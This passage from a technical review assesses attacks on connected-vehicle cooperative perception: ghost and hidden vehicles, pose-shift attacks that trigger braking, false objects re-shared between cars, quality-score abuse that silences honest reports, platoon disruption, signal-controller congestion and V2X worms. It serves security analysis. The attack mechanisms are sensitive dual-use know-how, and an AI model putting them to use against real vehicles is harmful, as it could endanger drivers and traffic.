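The simulations used two levels of sensor noise. At the low level, the typical position error for an object 100 metres away was 10 centimetres. This noise alone had little effect on the number of objects detected, but adding a typical satellite error of 2 metres produced about one extra object on average. At the high level, the typical error at 100 metres was 5 metres, and the receiver detected an average of four ghosts.

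These averages are for each 50-metre band of distance from the receiver. The researchers counted objects in ten bands out to 500 metres, so an average of four ghosts per band means about 40 in total.

Sharing data still helped. At the high noise level, a car using only its own sensors correctly located about 50% of the vehicles within 50 metres, compared with about 75% when it also used V2X data. Without any errors, those figures were 71% and 98%.

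The worst setting is pessimistic, since an error of 5 metres at 100 metres is far larger than a working lidar would normally make. The fusion software also treated each moment separately, and tracking the combined objects over time might remove many short-lived ghosts. However, the simulation assumed that all the cars' measurements were perfectly synchronised, which would tend to make the ghost count too low.

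An attack should be judged against the ghost vehicles that honest errors already produce. If there are already several, one more barely changes the total, but its location may matter more. Ghosts from honest errors are misplaced copies of real vehicles and usually appear near them, whereas an attacker would want a ghost in an empty lane ahead of the receiver. A fair test would run the same scenes with realistic errors, with and without the attack, and compare how often a ghost appears in the receiver's path.

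### Simulating sensor and message attacks together

Such a test needs a simulator that models sensors, traffic and radio messages at once. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) describes one that links three existing programs. CARLA generates the surroundings and the sensor data, SUMO moves the traffic, and Artery simulates the V2X messages. A single file defines the scene and the attacks, and the framework synchronizes the three programs.

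It can alter a lidar's points, falsify state messages, create ghost vehicles for Sybil attacks, and give a vehicle a false satellite position. Users can combine these attacks, for instance by interfering with a car's lidar while a ghost vehicle broadcasts from the same spot. They can also send the output directly to other researchers' driving software.

The published evaluation tested only the lidar attacks, using five minutes of simulated city driving and one detector, SECOND, running on one car's data. Moving points by up to 10 centimetres reduced the detector's accuracy to 73% of its normal level. Adding 300 false points reduced it to 78%, and removing 1% of the points reduced it to 92%. The software altered the points after the simulated lidar had recorded them, so the results do not show that anyone could cause the same changes from outside the car.

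Anagnostopoulos and colleagues showed that the three programs can run together and that the altered lidar data misleads a detector. They did not measure the effect of the false messages or positions, alone or combined with a lidar attack. No car merged its data with a neighbour's, and the evaluation did not examine how the attacks affected any car's driving. The framework's cars exchange state messages, so perception messages would have to be added before anyone could measure how a detection error spreads.

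## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

Premise 3 holds only if the receiving car drives differently because of the false data. Most attack studies examine only the detector's output. Three more steps lie between that output and the brakes, and each can reduce or enlarge an error.

### How errors fade or grow

A modular driving system divides the work among separate programs. The detector finds objects at one moment. A tracker links detections from successive moments into a history for each object, including its speed and direction. A predictor estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of those places.

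Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter to smooth out noise. In simplified form, it calculates:

new position = expected position + K × (detected position − expected position)

The expected position comes from the object's earlier motion, and K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much influence a new detection has. Suppose K is 0.5 and one detection places a neighbouring car 50 centimetres too far to the left. The tracked position is then wrong by 25 centimetres. If the next detections are correct, the error falls to about 12 centimetres and then 6, and the planner will probably never react.

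If every detection has the same half-metre error, the tracked position ends up half a metre off, which may still be harmless. But the tracker also estimates speed, so if the error grows from zero to half a metre over three frames (0.3 seconds at ten frames a second), the car seems to be moving sideways at about 1.7 metres per second. At that speed it would travel 3.3 metres in the next two seconds, almost the width of a lane, so the error can look like the start of a lane change.

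Hiding an object or adding a ghost also takes time, because trackers commonly wait for several detections before accepting a new object and keep an established one through short gaps. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracker running at 30 frames a second that drops an object only after 60 consecutive missed detections, so an attacker would have to hide a car from it for two seconds. A shorter limit would make hiding easier, but the tracker would also keep fewer objects that had really gone.

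In the simulated scenes that Liu and colleagues examined, accidental detection errors were mostly brief, and most were more than 50 metres from the car. An attacker would want a lasting error close to the receiving car.

### Half-metre shifts in recorded traffic

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested whether their pose-shift attack could produce such an error. Their attacker shifts the apparent position of a car near the receiver by at most half a metre in each of three successive frames. In a "move-in" attack, a car in the next lane seems to drift into the receiver's path. In a "move-out" attack, a car in the receiver's path seems to be outside it.

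The first tests of the move-in attack used recorded traffic, with 102 cases from the simulated OPV2V dataset and 45 from V2X-Real. The predictor, GRIP++, used twenty positions from an object's past two seconds to estimate its positions over the next two seconds. At most three of the twenty were false.

The shifts caused about 1.4 metres of what the paper calls cumulative tracking error. No single shift exceeded half a metre, so this figure seems to be a total over the three frames, not the distance between the car's tracked and real positions. As a result of the tracking error, the predictor's average error over the following two seconds was roughly 3 to 5 metres.

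The paper also reports mean prediction errors of almost 10 metres. These come from tests in which the attacker knew the receiver's predictor exactly, although the paper's threat model assumes no such knowledge. The median error in those tests was only about 3 metres, so a minority of very large errors must have raised the mean.

A larger prediction error isn't necessarily more dangerous. In one case at a junction, an average error of 1.7 metres brought the other car's predicted path within 0.87 metres of the receiver. In another case the error was 6.64 metres, but the predicted path curved away and never came within 8 metres. Zhang, Zhang and Mao therefore counted a case as dangerous if the predicted distance between the two cars fell below 3 metres, assuming that driving software would then brake hard.

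The table gives the mean prediction error for an attacker who knows the predictor, then the share of dangerous cases at three levels of attacker knowledge.

| Fusion model and data | Mean error without attack | Mean error, predictor known | Dangerous, predictor known | Dangerous, attacker can only query it | Dangerous, attacker plans with a different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 0.66 m | 9.74 m | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
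| V2VNet, simulated | 0.66 m | 9.78 m | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 0.66 m | 9.79 m | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 3.07 m | 5.68 m | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The last column is the most realistic, because an attacker is unlikely to know which predictor another car uses. Surprisingly, on two of the three simulated models, the attack did better in that column than with exact knowledge of the predictor. The receiver's predictor in those tests, Trajectron++, tends to pass noise from its input into its predictions, according to the paper. It also used only eight past positions, so three false ones would have had more influence.

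The attack had much less effect on the real recordings, where only three to five of the roughly 45 cases became dangerous. The predictor's average error was already about 3 metres without an attack, and the attack added less than 3 metres. The paper's headline figure, safety-critical behaviour in "up to 50%" of scenarios, applies to one fusion model on simulated data.

The choice of cases also favoured the attack. The 102 simulated cases came from only 13 driving scenarios, with the other car between 3.4 and 7.7 metres from the receiver. Zhang, Zhang and Mao point out that 102 of 120 candidate cases passed their filter, so suitable situations were not rare in the dataset. Even under attack, most of these close encounters were outside the danger zone. The median predicted distance was about 4.6 metres without an attack and between 3.7 and 4.4 metres with one.

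All these tests used recorded traffic, which the receiver could not affect. No car actually braked, and a "dangerous" case is one in which the software predicted a near miss.

### The same attack on a car that reacts

Zhang, Zhang and Mao then ran the attack in closed loop in the CARLA simulator. The receiving car detected, tracked and predicted the traffic around it, and an adaptive cruise control program set its speed. The car cruised at about 22 km/h.

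| Attack | Runs | Runs in which it worked | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-in: a car in the next lane seems to enter the receiver's lane | 12 | 9 (75%) | Braking on a clear road |
| Move-out: a stopped car partly blocking the lane seems to be outside it | 10 | 4 (40%) | Late braking |

The move-in attack slowed the car by an average of 11.7 km/h, or 52%, within a second. Passengers would notice this deceleration of about 3.3 metres per second squared, but it is less than half of what an emergency stop can reach. In the worst case the car slowed to 6.5 km/h, while one run that the paper presents as a success slowed it only to 18 km/h.

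In the four successful move-out runs, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. At 22 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres in 1.5 seconds and needs less than 3 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The delay therefore uses up much of the safety margin but does not make a crash inevitable. In two published examples, however, the car hit the obstacle at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h.

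The attack failed at different points in different runs. In one, it fooled the detector and the predictor, but the receiver kept its speed because the false lane change was too far ahead for the cruise control to treat the other car as a close leader. In another, the attacker altered only every other frame, and the obstacle reappeared in the lane in an unaltered one.

These are the best results on premise 3, because false shared data passed through every step and changed how a car drove. They don't give a reliable success rate. With 12 runs, a 75% result is compatible with a true rate of about 43% to 95%, and that range assumes the runs were a random sample. The attacker instead searched for roads on which the attack would work, and on some of those roads the car did not brake when the researchers repeated the runs.

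The simulation also had only two connected vehicles, the receiver and the attacker, so no honest vehicle could report the other car's true position. One might not have made much difference to the detector. On single recorded frames, honest vehicles within 10 metres of the object only reduced the average overlap (IoU) with the attacker's intended position from 0.63 to 0.60. But Zhang, Zhang and Mao did not test whether such a small change would prevent the braking.

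### Ghosts and hidden cars at junctions

Two other papers traced larger errors through to driving decisions. Zhang, Jin and colleagues recorded eight scenarios at Mcity, covering four kinds of traffic scene: a right turn on green, a left turn across traffic, a right turn at a T-junction, and a car pulling out from a parking place. For each kind, one attack added a ghost vehicle and another hid a real vehicle. The scenes included the attacker, the receiver and an honest connected car.

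The researchers ran the altered recordings through Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. In the right-turn scene, Apollo stopped the car to give way to a ghost vehicle on a crossing path. In the parking scene, the attack hid a car approaching from behind. The raw-point version failed in the last half second, too late to prevent the collision that Apollo reported. According to the paper, all eight attacks produced the intended stop or collision. Across the 400 recorded frames, they created or hid the chosen object 79% to 95% of the time, depending on the method.

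Apollo is a full driving system used outside the laboratory, so its response is good evidence that planning software can act on this kind of error. However, the collision happened only in software. Each recording lasted five seconds, and the approaching car followed its recorded path whatever Apollo did, whereas a driver on a real road might have braked or steered away.

Liu and colleagues give a simpler example in the paper that introduces SABER, a method for deciding how far to trust other vehicles. In a CARLA simulation, a car with a partly blocked view turned left across oncoming traffic. The researchers continuously deleted one oncoming vehicle from the car's list of obstacles, and the car and that vehicle collided.

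This was a single run, and it assumed premises 1 and 2 because it began with the vehicle already missing from the planner's input. Deleting the vehicle also removed anything the car's own sensors would have detected as the two drew closer, which false data from another car may not do.

If an attacker removes an object from the shared data and the receiver's own sensors cannot detect it, the receiver still has at least as much information as a car without V2X. The turn becomes more dangerous than usual only if the planner treats a missing report as evidence that the road is clear. A planner that edged forward until it could see, as a careful driver would, might avoid the crash.

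### A receiver that trusts its own sensors first

The closed-loop attack targeted objects in plain view, so a car could defeat it by giving priority to its own detections of such objects. Zhang, Zhang and Mao acknowledge this option, but argue that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this without losing information about hidden objects.

The difficulty is real for a cyclist half hidden behind a van, but much less convincing for a car five metres away in the next lane. The braking and collisions in the simulation are therefore mainly evidence about systems that merge all the data first and keep no separate record of what the car's own sensors detected.

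The same rule would have had mixed results at Mcity. In the parking scene, the receiver's own lidar had picked up points from the approaching car, so it had the information needed to avoid the collision. In the right-turn scene, the ghost was in the receiver's blind spot, where its sensors could neither confirm nor rule out the ghost, so giving way was a reasonable response to the report. Premise 3 is more secure for ghosts in hidden places, although the usual result is an unnecessary stop.

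### Systems without separate steps

The attacks described so far all targeted modular systems. Many newer designs are end-to-end, meaning one trained model turns sensor data into a driving decision, with no separate tracker or predictor for an attacker to exploit. Zhang, Zhang and Mao excluded end-to-end designs, and there seems to be very little research on how these designs respond to false shared data.

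The closest published test involves cars that describe the road to one another in ordinary language. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated four such cars in 32 CARLA scenarios. A language model in each car processed that car's camera images and the other cars' messages, then chose an action. The driving score combines how much of the route a car completes with penalties for collisions and other violations.

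| Condition | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 55.94 | 72.07% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| No messages | 34.72 | 55.71% | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| False content | 30.31 | 42.63% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Missing messages | 39.60 | 58.02% | 1.49 | 0.88 |

When messages contained false content, the cars scored slightly worse than with no messages. Most of the drop came from unfinished routes, which also gave the cars fewer chances to collide. Collisions rose only a little and stayed well below the level without messages. Randomly dropping parts of messages caused far more collisions than false content did.

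These results broadly support premise 3, since false messages clearly changed how the cars drove. They are weaker evidence about cars that manufacturers might sell, because the driving model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and the simulator paused until every model had responded. Even with honest messages, the cars completed less than three quarters of their routes.

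More conventional end-to-end systems may pay little attention to shared data. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) examined the driving examples used to train models on V2Xverse, a platform for cooperative driving. The expert driver in those examples braked for 7,158 identifiable causes, and the car's own sensors could detect 97.7% of them. None was a road user ahead that only a roadside unit had detected. A model trained on such examples has little chance to learn when shared data should change its decision, so it might ignore both false and true warnings.

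Li and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing every pedestrian from the cars' own camera and lidar data in 72 staged scenarios, so that only a roadside unit could report them. CoDriving, an end-to-end model that uses shared features, collided in 32 scenarios, compared with 19 when its own sensors worked. It evidently did not make full use of the roadside unit's information.

CoSel, the system that Li and colleagues propose, had collisions in 19 scenarios, compared with 17 when its sensors worked. Its planner uses only the car's own sensors to propose paths. A separate program then rejects any path that conflicts with a detected object, applying the same safety rule whether the car, a roadside unit or another vehicle reported the object.

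CoSel would probably also act on false reports, because it treats all sources equally. Its developers trained it on scenes from which they had deleted the car's own detections of real objects, so objects reported only by others were often real in training. The system also treats any walking pedestrian in its data as certain to exist. Li and colleagues tested only honest reports, but an insider who reported a nonexistent pedestrian stepping into the road would probably make a car using CoSel stop.

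Their results also show how long a car might have to wait for its own sensors to confirm a warning. In 303 episodes, objects that only the roadside unit had reported made the car's preferred path too risky. The car's own sensors confirmed the conflict within six seconds in 73% of these episodes, typically 1.4 seconds after the report. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in that time. In the other 27%, a car that required confirmation would still have been waiting after six seconds, even if the warning was true.

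## How the effect reaches vehicles beyond the first receiver

A car that brakes for a nonexistent object mainly affects its own passengers, unless the error spreads. Papers on vehicle networks use "propagation" for at least four ways this might happen. Other stations can relay a false message unchanged. A car can re-share a false object it received by reporting it in its own messages as part of its own data. Traffic can react when a deceived car brakes or swerves. Malware can copy itself from car to car, spreading the attacker's software and not just the false data. Evidence for one of these is of little use in judging the others.

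| Process | What spreads | Who signs it | Which vehicles it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaying | The original message | The original sender | Connected vehicles in the destination area |
| Re-sharing | An object in a new message | The car or roadside unit that repeats it | Connected vehicles near whoever repeats it |
| Reaction | Braking or steering | Nobody | Any vehicle nearby, with or without a radio |
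| Malware | The attacker's software | Each hijacked car signs its own false messages | Vehicles with the same software flaw |

### Relaying a message unchanged

State messages and perception messages travel only one hop, so relaying mostly concerns event warnings. Under the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's vehicle profile (2025), a warning can make up to ten hops by default, and the sender may set a lower limit to suit the size of the destination area. The suggested limit is one hop for a circle with a radius of 100 metres and three hops for 500 metres. Each further 250 metres adds one hop, so a warning for a one-kilometre radius would get five.

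Each car that receives the warning waits briefly before repeating it, and cars further from the last transmitter wait less. Once one car repeats the warning, the waiting cars that receive its transmission cancel their own.

An insider could therefore get a false warning to cars well outside radio range without further effort. But every copy carries the original signature, and the consortium requires cars to detect duplicates, so ten copies still count as one report from one sender. A car may also skip forwarding a warning if the centre of the destination area is too far away or the channel is overloaded, and it sends forwarded copies at the lowest radio priority. The cars reached only through relaying are the furthest from the supposed hazard and have the most time to respond. The likely harm is a detour or a slower approach, as in the simulation by Iqbal and colleagues in which a false accident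 warning made four cars take a longer route.

A dishonest relay has few options. If it changes the type or position of the event, the signature check fails. It can stay silent, but another car will usually forward the warning instead. The count of remaining hops is the weak point because it has to change at every relay, so the original signature can't cover it. A relay could misuse the count, or repeat a warning in a way that makes its neighbours cancel their copies while few new cars hear it. Either would make a genuine warning stop short. The cars that miss it lose its benefit, but they are no worse off than cars without V2X.

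### May a car report objects it has only heard about?

Re-sharing is more troubling because an honest sender gives the false object a new signature. It is hard to establish whether the standards allow re-sharing.

ETSI's 2023 specification for perception messages neither forbids nor requires a car to pass on objects reported by other cars. Much of the wording suggests that a car should report only what its own sensors detect. For example, the list of objects is for those "perceived through the sensory capabilities" of the sender. But the specification also allows the software to take its data from the Local Dynamic Map, which may contain objects received from other cars, and no clause requires it to leave those out.

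Two other provisions assume that cars will pass on some of the information they receive. One of the sensor types a car can list is defined in ETSI's data dictionary as a system that "aggregates information from other received ITS messages" (ITS stands for intelligent transport systems). The specification also allows a car to report a cluster of pedestrians or cyclists that it knows about from a message sent by one of their devices, and to add what its own sensors detect. The report includes the cluster's original identifier, so a receiver can tell where the information came from.

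For ordinary objects, a receiver often can't tell whether the sender detected the object itself or learned of it from another car's message. Senders don't have to link an object to the sensor that detected it. The data dictionary has one type for information combined from a car's own sensors and another for information combined from received messages, but none for a mixture of the two, which is what a fused map contains. Each sender also gives an object its own random number, so two reports of the same false object share only its position.

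Timestamps don't help much either. If a car sends an object from its fused map, the time of measurement must be the moment for which the software calculated the object's position. A car that heard about a ghost two seconds ago and has calculated its present position would therefore correctly give the present time.

The quality filter holds back objects that score 3 or less, but it may not stop a second-hand object. The score is the average of three ratings. An object that the car's own sensors have never detected should get zero for detection success and confidence, but its age rating rises by one every 100 milliseconds. If a designer counted age from the arrival of the first report, the age rating would reach 12 after 1.2 seconds, bringing the average to 4, and the object would pass. Counting age only from the first detection by the car's own sensors would avoid this. The specification's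 definition of the quality score supports that approach, but elsewhere the specification defines an object's age as the time the object has been known to the sender.

#### Roadside units that combine messages

The clearest plans for re-sharing involve roadside units. ETSI's 2019 study of the service describes a unit that receives perception messages and either forwards them or combines their contents in a new message. Another unit, at a junction, turns state messages into perception messages so that cars approaching from different directions receive information about each other before they are in radio range. For vehicles, the same use cases mention only sending and receiving.

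A roadside unit is clearly useful at a junction with tall buildings on every corner, but it can turn a car's false statement about itself into the unit's own report about that car. Receivers may well trust a fixed, publicly owned unit more than a passing car. According to the study, the unit must authorise every station whose state messages it uses, but an insider's car would pass that check.

The study also favored, in one respect, having senders share objects close to the level of the individual sensor. Sending objects from a fused list risks what it calls "filter cascades", in which one car's tracking software processes the output of another's. The second tracker may treat a smoothed estimate, built from many earlier reports, as a new measurement.

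### How a false object returns as confirmation

A design from the University of Sydney and the company Cohda Wireless takes the opposite approach and deliberately forwards fused objects. In *A Novel Probabilistic V2X Data Fusion Framework for Cooperative Perception* (Shan, Narula and colleagues, 2022), each car merges its own detections with the object histories, or tracks, that it receives from other cars, then broadcasts the updated tracks. The researchers argue that if cars shared only their own detections, a car without sensors could contribute nothing, and information would travel no further than one hop.

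Suppose an attacker tells car A about a lorry that doesn't exist, behind a building. Neither A nor its neighbour, car B, can see behind the building. A adds the lorry to its map and reports it to B. If the attacker has also sent B the false report, B seems to have two sources. B then broadcasts its own report of the lorry, and A receives what looks like confirmation from a car that had never sent a false message before, even though all the reports originate from the attacker's false claim.

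The arithmetic makes this worse if the software treats the reports as independent. The usual rule for combining two independent estimates of a position is:

1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two estimates (the squares of their typical errors) and v is the variance of the result. If A and B each hold the attacker's report with a typical error of 1 metre, one exchange reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5, and a second reduces it to 0.25. After ten exchanges, which take one second at ten messages a second, both cars would calculate a typical error of about 3 centimetres. Nobody has measured anything in the meantime. A real tracker adds some uncertainty at each step to allow for movement, so the figure would not fall quite so far.

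Shan and colleagues recognised this problem, which also affects honest data. One solution would be for messages to carry a history of where each piece of information came from, but they point out that the European message format has no fields for it. They instead used a method called covariance intersection, which is safe when the relation between two estimates is unknown. For a single coordinate it is:

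1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

The software picks the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that makes the merged estimate as precise as possible. If both estimates have a variance of 1, the merged estimate also has a variance of 1 whatever the weight, so A and B can exchange the same report repeatedly without becoming more certain of the lorry's position. In one of the paper's examples, merging the same estimate ten more times left the result unchanged.

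This caution reduces accuracy. In a simulation with four cars, a roadside unit and nine pedestrians, some pedestrians were in view of the roadside unit but out of range of the car doing the calculation. The typical error for these pedestrians was about 42 centimetres when the unit sent tracks, but about 17 centimetres when it sent its own detections, which the car could safely treat as independent. Keeping first-hand information separate can therefore improve accuracy as well as security, though the researchers still preferred tracks for messages between cars because tracks include speed and heading.

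Covariance intersection prevents false precision about the lorry's position, but it doesn't check that the lorry exists. In this design, a received track that matches nothing in the car's map starts a new track. Each track lists the names other stations use for it, but doesn't record how those stations learned of it. After the exchange, A's record of the ghost would list both the attacker and B, and a program that counted names would treat them as two independent observations.

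The design has some protection: if a neighbour that should be able to see an object doesn't report it, the software lowers the object's weight and may eventually drop it. An honest car with a clear view behind the building would therefore lower the ghost's weight. Cars without that view can't do this, and they are also the most likely to repeat the ghost to others.

Shan and colleagues did not model an attacker, and there seems to be no published measurement of how far a ghost would travel in this way or how long it would last after the attacker stopped sending. Their tests show that cars can act on information they receive. In a CARLA simulation, an automated car decided to give way to two pedestrians about 1.7 seconds before its own sensors detected either one. In a laboratory test with real vehicles, a car that did not use its own sensors for detection slowed for a person on a crossing,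 relying on data from another car and a roadside unit. It would presumably have slowed for a ghost there too.

### When a false report makes honest cars say less

A false report can also affect more vehicles by changing which objects honest cars leave out of their messages. When the radio channel is busy, cars waste capacity by all describing the same lorry, so ETSI suggests several ways to give an object lower priority if other stations have recently reported it. In one of these, a car lowers an object's priority if another station's report of it has a higher quality score than the car's own.

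An insider computes its own quality score, so it could report a real car in a slightly wrong place with the highest possible score. Honest neighbours might then drop their more accurate reports. The false position has to be close enough to the true one for the neighbours' software to match the two. Otherwise, the neighbours treat the false report as a separate object and keep reporting the real car.

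ETSI suggests a limit of ten consecutive omissions, which is one second at the fastest message rate and ten seconds at the slowest. ETSI had already warned in a 2019 study that such rules could suppress good information in favour of bad, though it was considering ordinary errors. The attack is an inference from the rules. It would matter mostly in dense traffic, where there are also more cars to contradict the attacker.

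### Braking that other traffic has to answer

Other vehicles can react to a deceived car without sharing a communication standard or running any particular software. If the deceived car brakes hard, the car behind must brake too or hit it, with or without a radio.

If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second car avoids a collision as long as its delay in braking is shorter than its time gap, the time it takes to reach the point where the car in front is now. A driver who follows one second behind at 100 km/h and takes 1.5 seconds to react will therefore hit the car in front. If that car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the two collide about 3.4 seconds after it starts braking, at a difference in speed of 38 km/h.

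When a connected car brakes for a hazard that does not exist, it broadcasts a V2X warning that it is braking hard. The braking is unnecessary, but a check on the warning's truth should not reject it, because the car really is slowing down. The warning also gives drivers several cars back more time to react, which makes a pile-up less likely. For traffic that is already following too closely, it probably does more good than harm.

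### How a platoon keeps its gaps

Reaction matters most in a platoon, where cars follow more closely than a human driver safely could. The system that makes this possible is cooperative adaptive cruise control, which adds radio data to ordinary radar cruise control. It aims for:

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × speed

The standstill distance is the few metres that remain when the cars have stopped. The controller then sets the car's acceleration, in simplified form, as:

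acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed) + acceleration transmitted by car ahead

Radar measures the gap and the difference in speed. The last term comes by radio and lets cars drive so close together. A message can report braking almost at once, whereas radar can detect it only after the speed has begun to change.

At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a time gap of 0.6 seconds is 15 metres, excluding the standstill distance. If the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the follower does not respond, the gap closes in 2.7 seconds. With a time gap of 1.4 seconds, or 35 metres, it takes 4.2 seconds. The follower in the platoon, which has the shorter gap, therefore has about a second and a half less for its other systems to detect the problem.

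Working radar changes the outcome considerably. Suppose the radio message is missing or falsely reports a steady speed, and the follower starts braking half a second late on radar data alone. If it then brakes as hard as the car ahead, the gap shrinks from 15 metres to 2.5 by the time both cars stop. With a one-second delay it would crash, while a car that had kept the 35-metre gap would still have 10 metres left.

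Radar gives less protection when the controller keeps using the transmitted acceleration. Suppose k₁ is 0.1, so the controller corrects by 0.1 metres per second squared for each metre of error in the gap. If the car ahead drives at a steady speed but keeps reporting an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the follower gradually moves closer until the gap is 10 metres too short, where the gap correction cancels out the false acceleration. The follower then stays 5 metres behind instead of 15, even though its radar measures the distance correctly the whole time. A larger false value would cause a collision unless a separate emergency brake intervened. A false report of 1 metre per second squared is not subtle, since a car that really accelerated at that rate for ten seconds would gain 36 km/h.

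In some platoon designs, every car also receives messages directly from the leader, so one false message from the leader affects all of them at once.

### String stability

String stability describes whether a disturbance grows or fades as it passes from car to car. If one car's speed dips, the dip in the next car's speed is that amount multiplied by a factor. A line of cars is string stable if this factor is never greater than 1, however quickly or slowly the speed varies. After ten vehicles, a factor of 1.1 increases the disturbance to 2.6 times its original size, while a factor of 0.9 reduces it to 0.35 times.

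In the closed-loop tests of the pose-shift attack by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, the deceived car slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h from about 22 km/h. If each car behind it had slowed 1.1 times as much as the one ahead, the seventh would have stopped. At 0.9 times, the seventh would have slowed by less than 6 km/h. The same attack could therefore cause a small traffic jam or almost no disruption, depending on how cars that the attacker never contacted respond.

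Tests on real cars provide good evidence of how disturbances spread, although they involved no attacker. In *Design and Experimental Evaluation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Ploeg, Scheepers and colleagues (2011) equipped six passenger cars with radio and found they could follow at time gaps well below one second without amplifying disturbances, as theory predicted. Commercial cars using radar alone have done worse. In *Are Commercially Implemented Adaptive Cruise Control Systems String Stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2021) tested seven models from 2018 and found that all seven amplified disturbances. When they drove a line of identical cars, a speed change of 6 miles per hour (10 km/h) at the front grew to 25 (40 km/h), and the cruise control in the last car switched off.

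Human drivers amplify disturbances too. In *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008) asked drivers to follow one another around a circular track at a steady speed. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road.

These experiments are the strongest support for premise 4. They show that unnecessary braking can spread and grow in ordinary traffic, whatever caused it. They also weaken the idea that the spread depends on V2X, because the cars in the 2021 tests did not communicate. Accurate radio data tends to reduce speed swings in a line of cars, and an attack that makes the cars fall back on radar cruise control may remove that benefit without any false braking.

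### Attacks on simulated platoons

Simulations of attacks on platoons consistently show that a single insider can disturb the whole line. Amoozadeh, Raghuramu and colleagues (2015), in *Security Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicle Streams and Their Impact on Cooperative Driving*, found that an insider could cause significant instability in a stream of cars using cooperative cruise control. One countermeasure they examined was switching to radar-only cruise control. This only works if the car notices the attack, and the car needs time to open the longer gap that radar requires.

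*Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) tested three platoon controllers against jamming and false data. Some controllers withstood the attacks much better than others, but each had a weakness that was easy to exploit. The researchers concluded that platoons need controllers that degrade gracefully as well as checks on incoming messages. How vulnerable a platoon is therefore depends on which controller the cars run and what it does when data is missing or wrong.

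*ComFASE* (Malik, Maleki and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that injects faults and attacks into simulated radio traffic. In its demonstration, delayed and blocked messages led to collisions in a platoon, and the frequency of collisions depended on the attack variant. Neither attack needs valid credentials, because the attacker adds no false content, so premise 1 is easier to satisfy for platoons than for most other targets. The demonstration is evidence more about lost data than about false inputs.

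An attacker inside the platoon may not need to falsify messages. *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment* (Dadras, Gerdes and Sharma, 2015) showed in theory and simulation that one car can make a platoon oscillate by changing its control settings and moving in the right rhythm. The other cars' sensors report these movements accurately and every message can be true, so better message checks would not stop this attack.

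In the platoon that Tzoannos and colleagues simulated, radar was also available but did not override the false speed. Together, these studies make disruption in a platoon very plausible. Collisions are less certain because they require the controller to keep relying on radio data while its radar shows the gap closing, and a separate emergency brake to be absent or too slow. Simulated platoons often lack such a brake, but cars on sale increasingly have one.

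### Traffic lights and whole road networks

A false message can affect the largest number of vehicles through equipment that controls traffic. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied a signal controller that was developed with US Department of Transportation funding and uses state messages to plan its green phases. While few cars are connected, the controller has to estimate how many unconnected cars are waiting. A single car that falsely reports that it has stopped far back in a lane can make the controller infer a queue back to that point and give green time to a lane that may be almost empty.

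In simulation, one attacking vehicle blocked an entire approach to the junction. While the jam lasted, 22% of vehicles needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally takes half a minute. Hardly any of the delayed drivers had to receive the false message, or even own a connected car. The attack causes delay rather than injury, and a detector in the road surface could reveal that the reported queue does not exist. Still, the simulation is more convincing evidence than most of the platoon studies that one false message can affect many vehicles, because the attack does not require an implausible failure of the victims' own sensors.

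There is much less evidence that crashes spread through a network. In Gaber and colleagues' city simulation, the run with false speeds had 88 collisions that did not involve a car acting on a false message, compared with 66 in the run without an attack and at most 75 in any other run. Some of the extra collisions may have been knock-on crashes, caused by a deceived car disrupting the traffic around it. But each kind of run was done only once, so much of the difference could be chance.

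### Malware that copies itself

Malware would be the most dangerous form of propagation, because each hijacked car becomes another insider with valid keys. Researchers have borrowed models from epidemiology to study it since the 2000s. In the simplest, the number of infected cars, I, grows at the rate:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

N is the number of vulnerable cars, and β is the number of cars each infected car infects per unit of time while nearly all vulnerable cars are still healthy. Growth is almost exponential at first and slows as vulnerable cars run out. If the number of infected cars doubled every 30 seconds, one infected car would lead to about a thousand in five minutes.

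Trullols-Cruces, Fiore and Barcelo-Ordinas combined such a model with simulated traffic on a large road network in *Worm Epidemics in Vehicular Networks* (2015). They found that a reasonably fast worm could infect thousands of vehicles within minutes. How far it spread depended on radio range, the share of cars with V2X and the share with the flaw. They also found that the mobile phone network could be used to contain an outbreak efficiently.

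All of this assumes that many cars on the same road share a flaw that lets a received message take over a car's software without any user action. The models calculate what would follow from such a flaw but give no evidence that one exists. There seems to be no public case of malware spreading from car to car over V2X radio. An attacker who wanted to take over thousands of cars would probably do better to attack a manufacturer's cloud service, as the flaw in Kia's system suggests, because that would reach cars wherever they were.

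## How receivers check what other vehicles report

A receiver can test a report only against something its designers trust more. That may be the laws of physics, the receiver's own sensors, other vehicles nearby, the sender's past record, or proof that the sender's software ran unaltered. Checks that rely on very little evidence tend to catch few false reports, but an attacker can try to imitate or corrupt each source that is added.

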